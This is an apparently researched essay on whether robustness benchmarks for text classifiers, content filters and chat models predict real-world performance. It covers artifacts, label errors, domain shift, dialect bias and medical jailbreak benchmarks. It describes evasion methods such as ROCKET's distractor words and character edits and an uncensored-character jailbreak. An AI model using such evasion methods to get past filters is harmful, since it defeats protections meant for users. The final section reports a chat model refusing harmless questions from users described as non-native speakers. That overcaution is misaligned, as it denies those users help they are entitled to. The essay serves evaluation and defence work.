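In this invented example, a test has 100 NLI items with two labels, 50 contradictions and 50 others. The model has learned only to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". The table shows how many items it gets right.

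| Items | Number | Before any attack | After synonym swaps | After adding "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions with "not" | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Contradictions without "not" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Others with "not" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Others without "not" | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 | 50 |

Synonym attacks usually change nouns, verbs and adjectives and leave "not" alone. This model's answers therefore stay the same, and its robust accuracy remains 85%. A model that compares the two sentences might also start at 85% but drop to 75%, because some swaps change a word it relies on. The benchmark would then rank the model that ignores the premise higher.

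The last column uses an attack from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in an MNLI test set. The phrase is true and irrelevant, so the correct labels stay the same. The model now answers "contradiction" to everything and gets 50 items right. Robust accuracy excludes ten of these, which the model got wrong before the attack and now gets right by luck, so it is only 40%.

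That failure is real, but it arises because the people who wrote the dataset used "not" more often under some labels than others. The same architecture would probably be unaffected by the phrase if it were trained on data where "not" is equally common under every label. The 40% is also a poor guide to the effect of other irrelevant additions, since "and true is true" would not change any of this model's answers. The same model therefore looks perfectly robust or very fragile depending on which phrase the benchmark's makers chose, and neither figure measures how it would perform against an attacker who can rewrite the premise.

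Real models are not this simple, but results with BERT show some of the same unevenness. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI, where it scored 83.5%. It averaged 63.5% on a group of stress tests that includes the negation test, but scored 82.2% on one of them, which adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.

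### Wrong labels and small differences

Wrong labels are common, and they are a separate problem from artifacts, which can occur even when every label is correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag items that looked mislabelled, and five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%.

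In IMDB, the set of film reviews that many text attacks start from, the label error rate was 2.9%, or 725 of 25,000 test reviews. Most workers agreed that the opposite label was right for 173 of those reviews, but no answer had a majority for the other 552, so many of these "errors" are probably reviews with no clear verdict.

Robustness benchmarks inherit these labelling mistakes, because an attack typically changes the wording of an item and keeps its label. Benchmarks can also end up with a higher share of wrong labels than the original dataset. Suppose 30 of 1,000 two-label items are mislabelled, and a model gives the truly correct answer 90% of the time. By the benchmark's labels, it fails on 97 of the 970 correctly labelled items and 27 of the 30 mislabelled ones. In a "challenging" test built from the items it failed, the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 22%. Checks by human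 annotators, such as those done for AdvGLUE, are therefore especially important for tests that keep only the texts that fooled a model.

A 3% labelling error rate is mostly harmless when judging a single filter that scores 85%. It matters more when a buyer compares two filters with similar scores, for example on the same 1,000 altered texts, 30 of which are mislabelled.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
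|---|---|---|
| Right on the 970 correctly labelled texts | 835 | 825 |
| Truly right on the 30 mislabelled texts | 28 | 16 |
| Robust accuracy by the original labels | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| Robust accuracy by corrected labels | 86.3% | 84.1% |

By the original labels, filter A gets credit for only two of the mislabelled texts and filter B for 14. B wins by 0.2 points, although A is really 2.2 points better. For a task with two labels, the relation is

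$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = \Delta_{\text{score}} + 2\,\Delta_{\text{mis}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{score}}$ is A's lead by the original labels and $\Delta_{\text{mis}}$ is its lead in truly correct answers on the mislabelled texts, as a share of the whole test (here 12 in 1,000). With 3% of labels wrong, a reported difference could be off by as much as 6 points.

It will rarely be that bad. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to how the filters answer, they shrink the true gap by only 6%, from 2.2 points to about 2.1, and the order stays the same. The order can change when one system repeats the dataset's mistakes more often than the other, for instance because its training data came from the same source. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition, where larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, but correcting the labels didn't change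 the rankings on two image benchmarks. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a benchmark for models that describe images, and the ranking by F1 score changed.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven current benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models should match the official answer more often than weaker ones. When they match it less often, the official answer is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 weighed up the verdicts of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 items that looked worst by this test to be mislabelled. Some of the errors came unchanged from older datasets. In a real case of filter B, one reward model (a model that scores replies, often for use in training) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that it had seen similar data in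 training or that its developers had tuned it to the benchmark.

Wrong labels can also hide weaknesses. When models reach 95% on a test, people tend to blame the remaining errors on bad labels and stop investigating. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples of fifteen such benchmarks and inspected by hand every item that at least one leading model had got wrong. In reading comprehension datasets, including SQuAD's successor, up to 30% of the items were faulty. One item reads, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" For most benchmarks, label noise explained over half of the models' failures. But after the faulty items were removed, genuine mistakes on simple questions remained, and on most tasks no model was perfect. If a model is used as a filter, attackers will look for these remaining mistakes.

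The share of debatable items in a test set affects scores even when no labels are wrong. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, divided SQuAD and MNLI test items into ten groups by how much the annotators had disagreed. The standard deviation of a typical model's F1 score across these groups was 6.6 points on SQuAD and 7.7 on MNLI, compared with about 1 for random groups of the same size. Scores on two robustness tests can therefore differ by several points because one test contains more debatable items.

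### Does removing artifacts make models more robust?

One response to artifacts is to remove them, either from the data or from what the model learns. Filtering the data is the blunter method, and Gururangan and colleagues warned early on that it can backfire. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new clue to the label.

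In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested filtering by using an algorithm to discard the 90% of SNLI's training data that simple classifiers labelled most easily, then training RoBERTa on the rest. Results on HANS improved, from 28.2% to 46.3% on one of its three parts, but average accuracy on SNLI items altered by character swaps, synonyms and similar changes fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. Robustness also fell in question answering and image recognition, and Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly hurts robustness.

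Their figures allow a milder reading. Filtering seems to have made the model worse at the task in general, not more sensitive to small changes. It cut accuracy on unaltered SNLI items from 89.6% to 62.6%, which is unsurprising because it removed nine-tenths of the training data. The filtered model did no worse on altered text than on unaltered text, while the unfiltered model's accuracy fell by about ten points. A buyer would still prefer the unfiltered model, since it gets more of the altered texts right.

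The gentler method, usually called debiasing, keeps all the data. Researchers first train a small model on only the suspected clue, such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. They then train the main model with less weight on the examples that the small model gets right, or combine the two models' predictions during training so that the main model gains little from learning the same clue. In Gokhale and colleagues' experiments, debiasing RoBERTa raised accuracy on altered SNLI items by only 0.4 points, from 79.65% to 80.07%, and lowered it on unaltered items by almost eight points.

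Liu and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Debiasing BERT against shared words raised its HANS score from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered its score from 73.9% to 70.1% on items chosen so that models couldn't rely on clues in the hypothesis. Debiasing it against sentence length lowered the HANS score to between 57% and 60%, and multiplying the weights for three biases together lowered it to 54.6%. Training three separate models and combining their answers gave 72.5% on HANS, with little or no loss elsewhere. The large version of RoBERTa, a stronger model, reached 80.0% on HANS without any debiasing.

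More recent attempts have run into similar limits. *UNMASK* automatically searches for shortcuts and then debiases against them. This raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered its MNLI accuracy by about one point, but the HANS result is still close to chance and varied widely between training runs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* gave models a diagram of each sentence's meaning alongside the text. The models went from answering "entailment" for almost every HANS pair to answering "non-entailment" for about 87% of them, which is hardly better because half the pairs are entailments. Fomin tried four standard remedies on the prompt classifiers, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

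Debiasing can therefore fix a known shortcut, but the evidence does not support treating a better HANS score as a sign of general robustness.

### When a learned shortcut is a real weakness

If the vendor trained the filter on a dataset full of artifacts, the filter has learned them, and an evader who finds one by chance can use it. The company might therefore reply that a shortcut's origin doesn't matter, which is partly right. BERT trained on MNLI does confuse "the actor paid the judge" with its reverse, and anyone who deployed that model would have the same problem. But McCoy and colleagues reduced the problem by adding HANS-like examples to the training data, which suggests that much of the weakness came from the data.

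But the reply applies only when a model fails the test. A model that scores well because the test shares its artifacts loses that advantage in deployment, since users do not write like a crowdworker contradicting a photo caption. The reply also depends on the tested and deployed models having been trained on the same data. Researchers often fine-tune their own copy of a model on a benchmark's training set before attacking that copy. If the vendor's filter was trained on other data, it may have none of the published weaknesses but several others that nobody has looked for.

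To find out which case applies, the company can ask the vendor which datasets the filter learned from and whether the robustness test took items from any of them. If the test did, the vendor can retrain the filter without that dataset and run the test again, as Fomin did. The company can also use the answer to choose an attack to try. If most of the harmless training examples were office emails, for example, it could put a harmful request into the layout of an office email and see whether it gets through.

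## Do results on movie reviews and Wikipedia carry over to other text?

A benchmark with correct labels and no artifacts would still cover only the kinds of text its makers chose. Research on text attacks has mostly used the same few kinds. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lists the tasks and datasets in 11 papers on text attacks from 2018 to 2021. All 11 attacked sentiment classifiers, ten of them on film reviews from IMDB or SST-2. Nine used inference pairs and eight used AG News. Only three included a task where someone might want to evade detection, two with fake news and one with hate speech.

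The same datasets also appear outside this small sample of eleven papers. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected the training and test sets used in 177 language-processing papers from 2020 to 2022. Thirteen training sets, including SNLI, MNLI, SQuAD and AG News, appeared in at least four papers that tested robustness. Other research tries to prove mathematically that no change of a given kind can alter a classifier's answer. In that research, *NLP Verification* (2024) found only one earlier study that used a safety-critical dataset, a collection of toxic comments.

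*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still tests its detector on AG News, IMDB and SST-2. Shared datasets make it easier to compare new results with old ones. But *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that IMDB covers a narrow domain and that its sentiment labels do not specifically concern security.

### What changes with the domain

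The most obvious change is vocabulary. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates features that bear on the right answer from background features such as writing style, and both can change between domains. Tweets, for instance, express sentiment differently from film reviews. Vocabulary also affects which perturbations are fair. A couple of wrong letters rarely matter in a film review, but in a medical note they can turn "hypertension" into "hypotension", the opposite condition.

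Length varies even more. An SST-2 text averages 20 words, an AG News item 43 and an IMDB review 215. An attacker has more words to change in a long text, but the classifier also has more clues left after each change.

The proportion of harmful messages affects how strict a filter can be. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the messages it blocks are harmful. If only 1% of a company's messages are harmful, the filter blocks 95 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so only 16% of the messages it blocks are harmful. The company would probably make the filter more lenient to avoid blocking ordinary users. Attackers would then face a weaker filter than the one its vendor tested.

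The harm an error does also depends on its direction. Sentiment benchmarks usually count an attack as equally successful whether it gets a positive review labeled negative or a negative one labeled positive. Someone evading a content filter only wants harmful messages labeled harmless. If half the altered texts behind the vendor's 85% were harmless, the filter might have scored 95% on those and 75% on the harmful ones.

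Finally, few people have a reason to attack a classifier of film reviews, so testing one can't show how hard a motivated attacker would try. Li and colleagues argue that resistance to rare and unnatural text clearly matters when attackers are motivated enough to look for such text, as in fake news and access control. They say it also matters, even without an attacker, for systems whose errors could be devastating and for systems that people use everywhere in unforeseeable ways. For example, Facebook once mistranslated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack it", and police arrested the man who had posted it.

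### Attacks on security tasks

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to reveal a security problem should test on security tasks and consider what real attackers want. They don't object to film reviews for other purposes, such as explaining a model's decisions or producing extra training data. For security research they assembled Advbench (unrelated to AdvBench, the list of harmful requests), which has ten datasets covering five tasks:

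- **Misinformation:** telling satire, hoaxes and propaganda from ordinary news.
- **Disinformation:** spotting inauthentic product reviews.
- **Toxic text:** spotting abusive tweets and Wikipedia comments.
- **Spam:** sorting two collections of emails.
- **Sensitive information:** finding text in the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, that should not leave the organisation.

They attacked a BERT classifier on each dataset. Its accuracy before any attack was between 92.1% and 99.7%. Like the teenager in the first threat model, the attacker saw only the classifier's decisions. Most published attacks also use confidence scores or internal gradients.

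Chen and colleagues compared established attacks with ROCKET, a simple method they based partly on real evasion attempts. ROCKET first adds distracting words that are typical of the class the attacker wants, such as "peace" in toxic text or "Reuters" in fake news. It then inserts spaces or stray characters into words, or deletes, swaps or replaces letters, until the classifier's output changes. The table gives attack success rates for ROCKET and two established methods that replace words, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

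| Dataset | Average length (words) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news | 535 | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Satirical news | 703 | 2.9% | 30.6% | 4.4% |
| Amazon beauty reviews | 99 | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% |
| Computer-generated reviews | 67 | 18.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Abusive tweets | 14 | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 67 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 64.2% |
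| Enron spam | 311 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| SpamAssassin | 292 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 22 | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% |
| Sensitive emails (FAS) | 28 | 17.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% |

ROCKET's success rate against BERT classifiers ranges from 1.1% on spam to 97.2% on computer-generated reviews. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets would get a misleading picture of how robust BERT is on other text.

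Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the lack of confidence scores and partly to distinctive features that make some of these tasks easy for the classifier. The second explanation doesn't fit every case, since ROCKET did best on the computer-generated reviews, which BERT classified with 99.1% accuracy. Length fits ROCKET's results better. Its success rate was below 8% on all four datasets whose texts average more than 290 words, and at least 38% on the six whose texts average under 100. But length and task vary together here, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Length also can't explain everything, because ROCKET's rates on the two sets of product reviews differ by almost 60 percentage points, though the reviews are fairly similar in length.

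BERT-Attack's high success rates are partly illusory because its altered texts often lose the attacker's meaning. Human annotators scored how well the texts kept that meaning on a scale from 0 to 2. On toxic text, BERT-Attack averaged 0.35 and ROCKET 1.98. ROCKET also needed fewer attempts. On tweets it averaged about 19 queries, which even a casual attacker could manage, compared with 139 for BERT-Attack.

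The effectiveness of defences also varied with the domain. Chen and colleagues tested one that replaces unusually rare words with common ones. It restored 85% of the tweets that TextFooler had successfully altered, but only 4% of the computer-generated reviews. Against ROCKET, which mostly doesn't substitute words, it restored 13% of the tweets and 0.3% of the reviews.

These results come from a single model, and some of the datasets only loosely represent the security problem. Part of the misinformation data comes from the Onion, a satirical newspaper that has no reason to evade a fake-news detector. One "disinformation" dataset consists of Amazon reviews without a verification mark, many of which may be honest. Other benchmarks focus on a single security problem. For example, *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks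 on misinformation classifiers. A company that filters chat messages would still have to check whether its users' messages resemble any of this text.

### The same kind of questions about different text

The datasets in Advbench differ in task, length and labelling method. To isolate the effect of the source text, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD, one each from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They matched the passages in length to the originals and had crowdworkers write questions under nearly the same instructions and pay. Each test set has about 7,900 to 10,100 questions.

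They then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. For comparison, they also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others. The table shows how much lower F1 scores were than on the original SQuAD.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
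| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Models scored only slightly lower on new Wikipedia passages, so their SQuAD scores were mostly accurate for Wikipedia, although many people had suspected that years of tuning against the dataset had inflated them. The scores were much too high for Reddit and Amazon text. People found the new passages only slightly harder, so unanswerable questions can't account for most of the drop. Miller and colleagues also checked the new sets for different types of answer, more complex sentences and harder reasoning, but none of these explained much of the drop.

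The ranking of the models changed much less than their scores. Models that did well on SQuAD generally did well on all four new sets, and one version of BERT came eighth on both SQuAD and the Amazon set. One exception was XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, which came fifth on Amazon reviews and lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times set, where BERT lost about 2. Training on more varied data didn't reliably help. The best of the models trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others trained that way were hardly more robust than the SQuAD models.

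Larger models have closed some of these gaps. Gupta and colleagues trained 19 models, with up to about 13 billion parameters, and tested them on commonly used pairs of training and test sets from different sources. On 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar text and lost no more than 3 points on unfamiliar text. Relatively few failures remained in sentiment classification and inference, but scores still dropped clearly on almost all the pairs for checking factual claims and recognising paraphrases. Sentiment classification, the task that all 11 attack papers had in common, is therefore one of the easier tests of whether a model can handle unfamiliar text.

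In reading comprehension, the best of these models scored 66.6 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, about 25 points below its score on familiar text. That gap probably overstates the effect of the domain. Miller and colleagues point out that human scores on NewsQA and SQuAD also differ by 10 points, and that such datasets differ in how people wrote the questions as well as in their passages.

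### Does coping with new domains go with resisting attacks?

Miller's test sets contain no passages written by an attacker. If models that handle unfamiliar text well also resisted attacks, a buyer could use their performance on unfamiliar text, which is easier to test, as a guide to how well they resist attacks.

Gokhale and colleagues, whose filtering and debiasing experiments came up earlier, measured both. For question answering, they trained BERT on one dataset, changed the training in four ways, and recorded the share of exactly correct answers on six other datasets and on questions altered by misspellings, synonyms and similar changes. The table shows the difference from ordinary training in percentage points.

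| Change to training | Unfamiliar datasets | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Add five other question-answering datasets | +9.8 | +1.4 |
| Add altered copies of the training questions | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Debias the model | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Discard the 90% of examples that are easiest to guess | −11.5 | −12.2 |

Performance on altered items and performance on out-of-domain tests mostly moved in the same direction, but a large gain on one came with only a small gain on the other. Discarding data lowered both, and it lowered the score on ordinary questions by 14 points. In natural language inference, the same filtering lowered accuracy on altered items but raised average accuracy on the out-of-domain tests from 61.7% to 65.8%. However, those tests include HANS and other sets built around known shortcuts, so they are a poor measure of how a model handles text from a new source.

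*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) shows theoretically that, without further conditions, improving adversarial robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better performance in new domains, and gives cases where the two are negatively correlated. According to the paper, they often improve together because training against attacks also acts as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Gokhale and colleagues cite a more encouraging theoretical result, but it covers only distributions within a limited distance of the training data.

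There is little evidence from chat models. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) applied two prompting remedies to three models and checked whether scores on altered text correlated with scores on product reviews and medical diagnosis. They found no clear correlation for the smaller Llama 2 model, a negative one for the larger Llama 2 model and a positive one for Mixtral. Each result rests on three or four scores per benchmark, and the medical test had only 100 cases, so the differences between models may be noise.

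*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes OODRobustBench, which tests whether image classifiers' robustness to attacks in one domain predicts their robustness to attacks in another. Robustness fell considerably on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers that were most robust on familiar data tended to remain the most robust. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern without attacks, with models largely keeping their ranking in a new domain even though their performance changed. It is unclear whether the same holds for text under attack.

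### Chat models in medicine and finance

With chat models, the domain also affects which requests are harmful. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for healthcare, includes a jailbreak that tells the model to play an uncensored character and then asks what medicine to give for chest pain in order to avoid emergency care. A general list of harmful requests might well omit this question because it doesn't sound malicious, even though answering it could lead to someone's death.

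In CLINIC's tests, proprietary models refused such jailbreaks most often, while models specialised in medicine did only moderately well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which contains over 52,000 adversarial conversations about medical ethics in Japanese, found a similar pattern. Many commercial models scored high on both robustness and helpfulness, and the medical models scored low on both. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) compared five general models with XuanYuan, a model specialised in finance. The general models almost never complied with plainly worded requests for help with financial wrongdoing, but XuanYuan did so more often.

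Specialised training may weaken a model's safeguards, but these comparisons don't isolate its effect. XuanYuan, for example, dates from 2023, while the five models compared with it date from 2024 and 2025, so it may have had less safety training. A fair test would compare one model before and after specialised training. Until someone has done that for the model in question, a company that adapts a chat model to its own records shouldn't assume that the original's HarmBench score still applies.

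A benchmark from the right domain may still not test adversarial robustness. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (2025) points out that MedSafetyBench, an earlier set of medical requests, tests whether models refuse direct harmful requests, not whether they resist attacks. Similarly, the near-perfect refusal rates in FinSafetyBench's plain test show only that the general models recognise financial wrongdoing when nobody is disguising it.

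### What a result from one domain supports

A weakness found in one domain is evidence of a possible weakness in another, and the strength of that evidence depends on the cause. If stray characters fool a classifier of abusive tweets, the likely cause is that the model can't recognize the damaged words, which has little to do with Twitter. A similar classifier for customer messages may well have the same problem, but it may not, since ROCKET hardly ever succeeded on spam. Weaknesses caused by annotation artifacts are less likely to carry over.

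A pass transfers less well, because it depends on conditions that may not hold in the new domain. BERT may have resisted attacks on the spam datasets because the emails were long or had obvious signs of spam, which may not be true of a fifteen-word chat message. The film-review tests also contain few of the words that a filter for harmful requests has to recognise, so a pass there doesn't show whether a model would recognise those words when they are misspelled.

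To find out, the company could take 200 harmful messages of typical length from its own records, apply ROCKET's changes and count how many get through. If the vendor's 85% came from whole film reviews, it makes sense to test the shortest messages first.

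## Whose language do the benchmarks represent?

Text from the right domain can still come from a narrow group of people. A benchmark may contain little text in a dialect or language that many of the company's users write, and its annotators may not know that dialect or language. It may also mention some groups of people mainly in abusive sentences, or describe them in ways that make no sense. A dataset can be skewed in who wrote the text, who labelled it or whom it describes without being skewed in the other two.

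### One filter, three different scores

Suppose that the company's users fall into two groups who write differently, and that a vendor tests the filter on altered harmful messages in both groups' language. Robust accuracy is 92% for group A's language and 62% for group B's. If a share $w$ of the messages is in group B's language, the overall robust accuracy in per cent is

$$R(w) = 92(1-w) + 62w = 92 - 30w$$

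| Mix of harmful messages | Share in group B's language | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 5% | 90.5% |
| The company's users | 40% | 80% |
| Attackers who all use group B's language | 100% | 62% |

The vendor would report 90.5%, the correct average for the benchmark. The company should expect 80% if harmful messages arrive in the same proportions as its other messages. The 80% figure helps it estimate how many harmful messages will get through in a month, but only until attackers notice the weakness and switch to group B's language, as with the mixed-language slang described earlier.

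Group B's subgroup score and the worst case are both 62% only because the example is so simple. The subgroup score is an average over all of group B's language. If that language has two equally common dialects, with robust accuracies of 80% and 44%, the subgroup score is still 62%, but an attacker can use the second dialect, where the filter works only 44% of the time.

The average can also improve while the filter gets worse for group B. If the vendor retrains the filter and robust accuracy rises to 93% for group A but falls to 47% for group B, the benchmark average goes up from 90.5% to 90.7%.

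### African American English in abuse datasets

The best-known evidence of such skew concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. They used an existing language model to estimate, from each tweet's vocabulary, the probability that it was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

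They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets in its test set offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English (text whose vocabulary is typical of areas with many white residents). Yet its accuracy was higher on AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because the crowdworkers had labelled most of the dataset offensive, so a classifier that labels most AAE tweets offensive will usually match their labels. Accuracy by group can therefore hide a large difference in wrongful blocking.

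The second classifier called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive when the annotators had not, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets. It also labelled as harmless 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets. Someone trying to evade this classifier would therefore have more success writing in White-aligned English, and ordinary AAE speakers would face most of the wrongful blocking.

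Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets. They then ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets, 1.1 million from users who mostly wrote in African American English (AAE) and 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote in White-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label significantly more often to the AAE tweets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the White-aligned tweets.

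Since nobody had labelled these tweets, some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people write abusive tweets. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same suspect word. The gaps mostly shrank but did not disappear. Their study is not fully independent of Sap's, because both use two of the same datasets and the same model to estimate dialect.

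The choice of text and the labels probably both contributed. Researchers often collect tweets for such datasets by searching for slurs. One slur that many African Americans have reclaimed as a friendly term appeared in 2.25% of the African American English (AAE) tweets and 0.15% of the others, so searching for it would return disproportionately many AAE tweets. Annotators then label these tweets without knowing who wrote them.

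Sap and colleagues tested the effect of the missing context by having crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task, with different workers for each version and five annotations per tweet. Without extra information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when the task gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have just wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of all the workers were white. Still, a label that changes so easily is an unreliable basis for counting a filter's mistakes.

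### Whose judgements do the labels match?

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) extended the question beyond race and the United States in *NLPositionality*. They took 300 items from a dataset about socially acceptable behaviour and 300 from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, and had volunteers judge them again on a website for online experiments, collecting 16,299 judgements from 1,096 people in 87 countries. For each demographic group, they averaged the judgements of each item and correlated these averages with the dataset's labels and with the outputs of several models.

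The labels agreed most closely with the judgments of people from English-speaking countries, white people, college graduates and people in their twenties. These groups resemble the datasets' own annotators, who in Dynahate's case were mostly young, white, British and native speakers of English. The table shows the correlations for hate speech.

| Labels or model | Native English speakers | Others |
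|---|---|---|
| Dynahate's labels | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Rewire (commercial hate speech detector) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| HateRoBERTa (research model) | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Perspective (Google's toxicity scorer) | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The difference in group size exaggerates these gaps. Native speakers supplied about twelve judgements per item and the others between three and four. Averages of fewer judgements are noisier, which lowers their correlations. A rough correction based on agreement within each group halves the gap for Dynahate's labels and removes it for GPT-4, HateRoBERTa and Perspective, but leaves a gap for Rewire. The finding that labels reflect the people who made them therefore holds up better than the finding that all the models share the same skew.

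Recruiting more varied labellers seems the obvious remedy. Chen and Lee (2026) estimated its effect in *Whose Judgments Count?*. They used the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan to simulate teams of twenty moderators with different compositions. In each run, one team member, chosen at random from those who had rated a comment, decided whether it stayed. For each group, they then calculated how much of the toxicity it perceived had been removed.

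As the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the US population narrowed most gaps but not all. With that team and three others modelled on real populations, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, at 10.6% to 13.5%. Gay, lesbian and bisexual users fared worse than other users until their share of the team passed about 40%, far more than their share of the population. Proportional representation still leaves a small group outvoted when its standards differ from everyone else's.

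These are simulations, and real moderators follow a platform's rules. But together with Sap's results, they suggest that labels can fail the same group in two ways. A filter may block Black users' harmless messages because annotators misread the dialect, and leave up messages that Black users find toxic because annotators find them tolerable. Making the filter block less would correct only the first error.

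### How benchmarks describe groups

A dataset can also include a group mainly as a target of abuse. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier finding that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because the word "gay" appeared so often in abusive comments in its training data. An adversarial test made only of harmful messages would not reveal this error, because the filter should block every message in it.

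Researchers have built separate fairness benchmarks to detect such problems, but these can be faulty too. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) inspected four benchmarks that test for stereotypes. Two, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, check whether a language model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a contrasting one. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, check whether a system links "he" or "she" to an occupation based on which gender is more common in it. Four of the researchers drew up a list of defects, then labelled a random sample of about 100 tests from each dataset.

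| Benchmark | Tests free of every listed defect | Free of all but basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, requiring world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

One StereoSet test is meant to concern race. Its context sentence is about liking Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelt, and the model must choose between an exchange student who excels at art and one who excels at football. Neither choice seems to reveal anything about racial stereotypes. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one.

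Most of the tests in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had a serious fault, such as no recognisable stereotype or two groups that cannot sensibly be compared. The list counts even a single typo against a test, but the results for these two benchmarks are hardly better in the last column of the table, which excludes typos, grammatical slips and similar errors. A vendor who cites good results on a fairness benchmark as proof that a robust filter treats everyone alike therefore has to defend the benchmark as well.

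### Dialect and non-native English in chat models

Studies of chat models have mostly measured the quality of answers, and only a few have also counted refusals. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) gave three models questions about science and common misconceptions, along with a short description of the user. The version of Claude tested refused almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a foreign, non-native speaker with little education. Llama 3 refused such users 1.83% of the time and GPT-4 0.03%. The questions were harmless, so these refusals protected nobody. The study measured how models respond to an explicit description of a user, but real users reveal these traits less directly.

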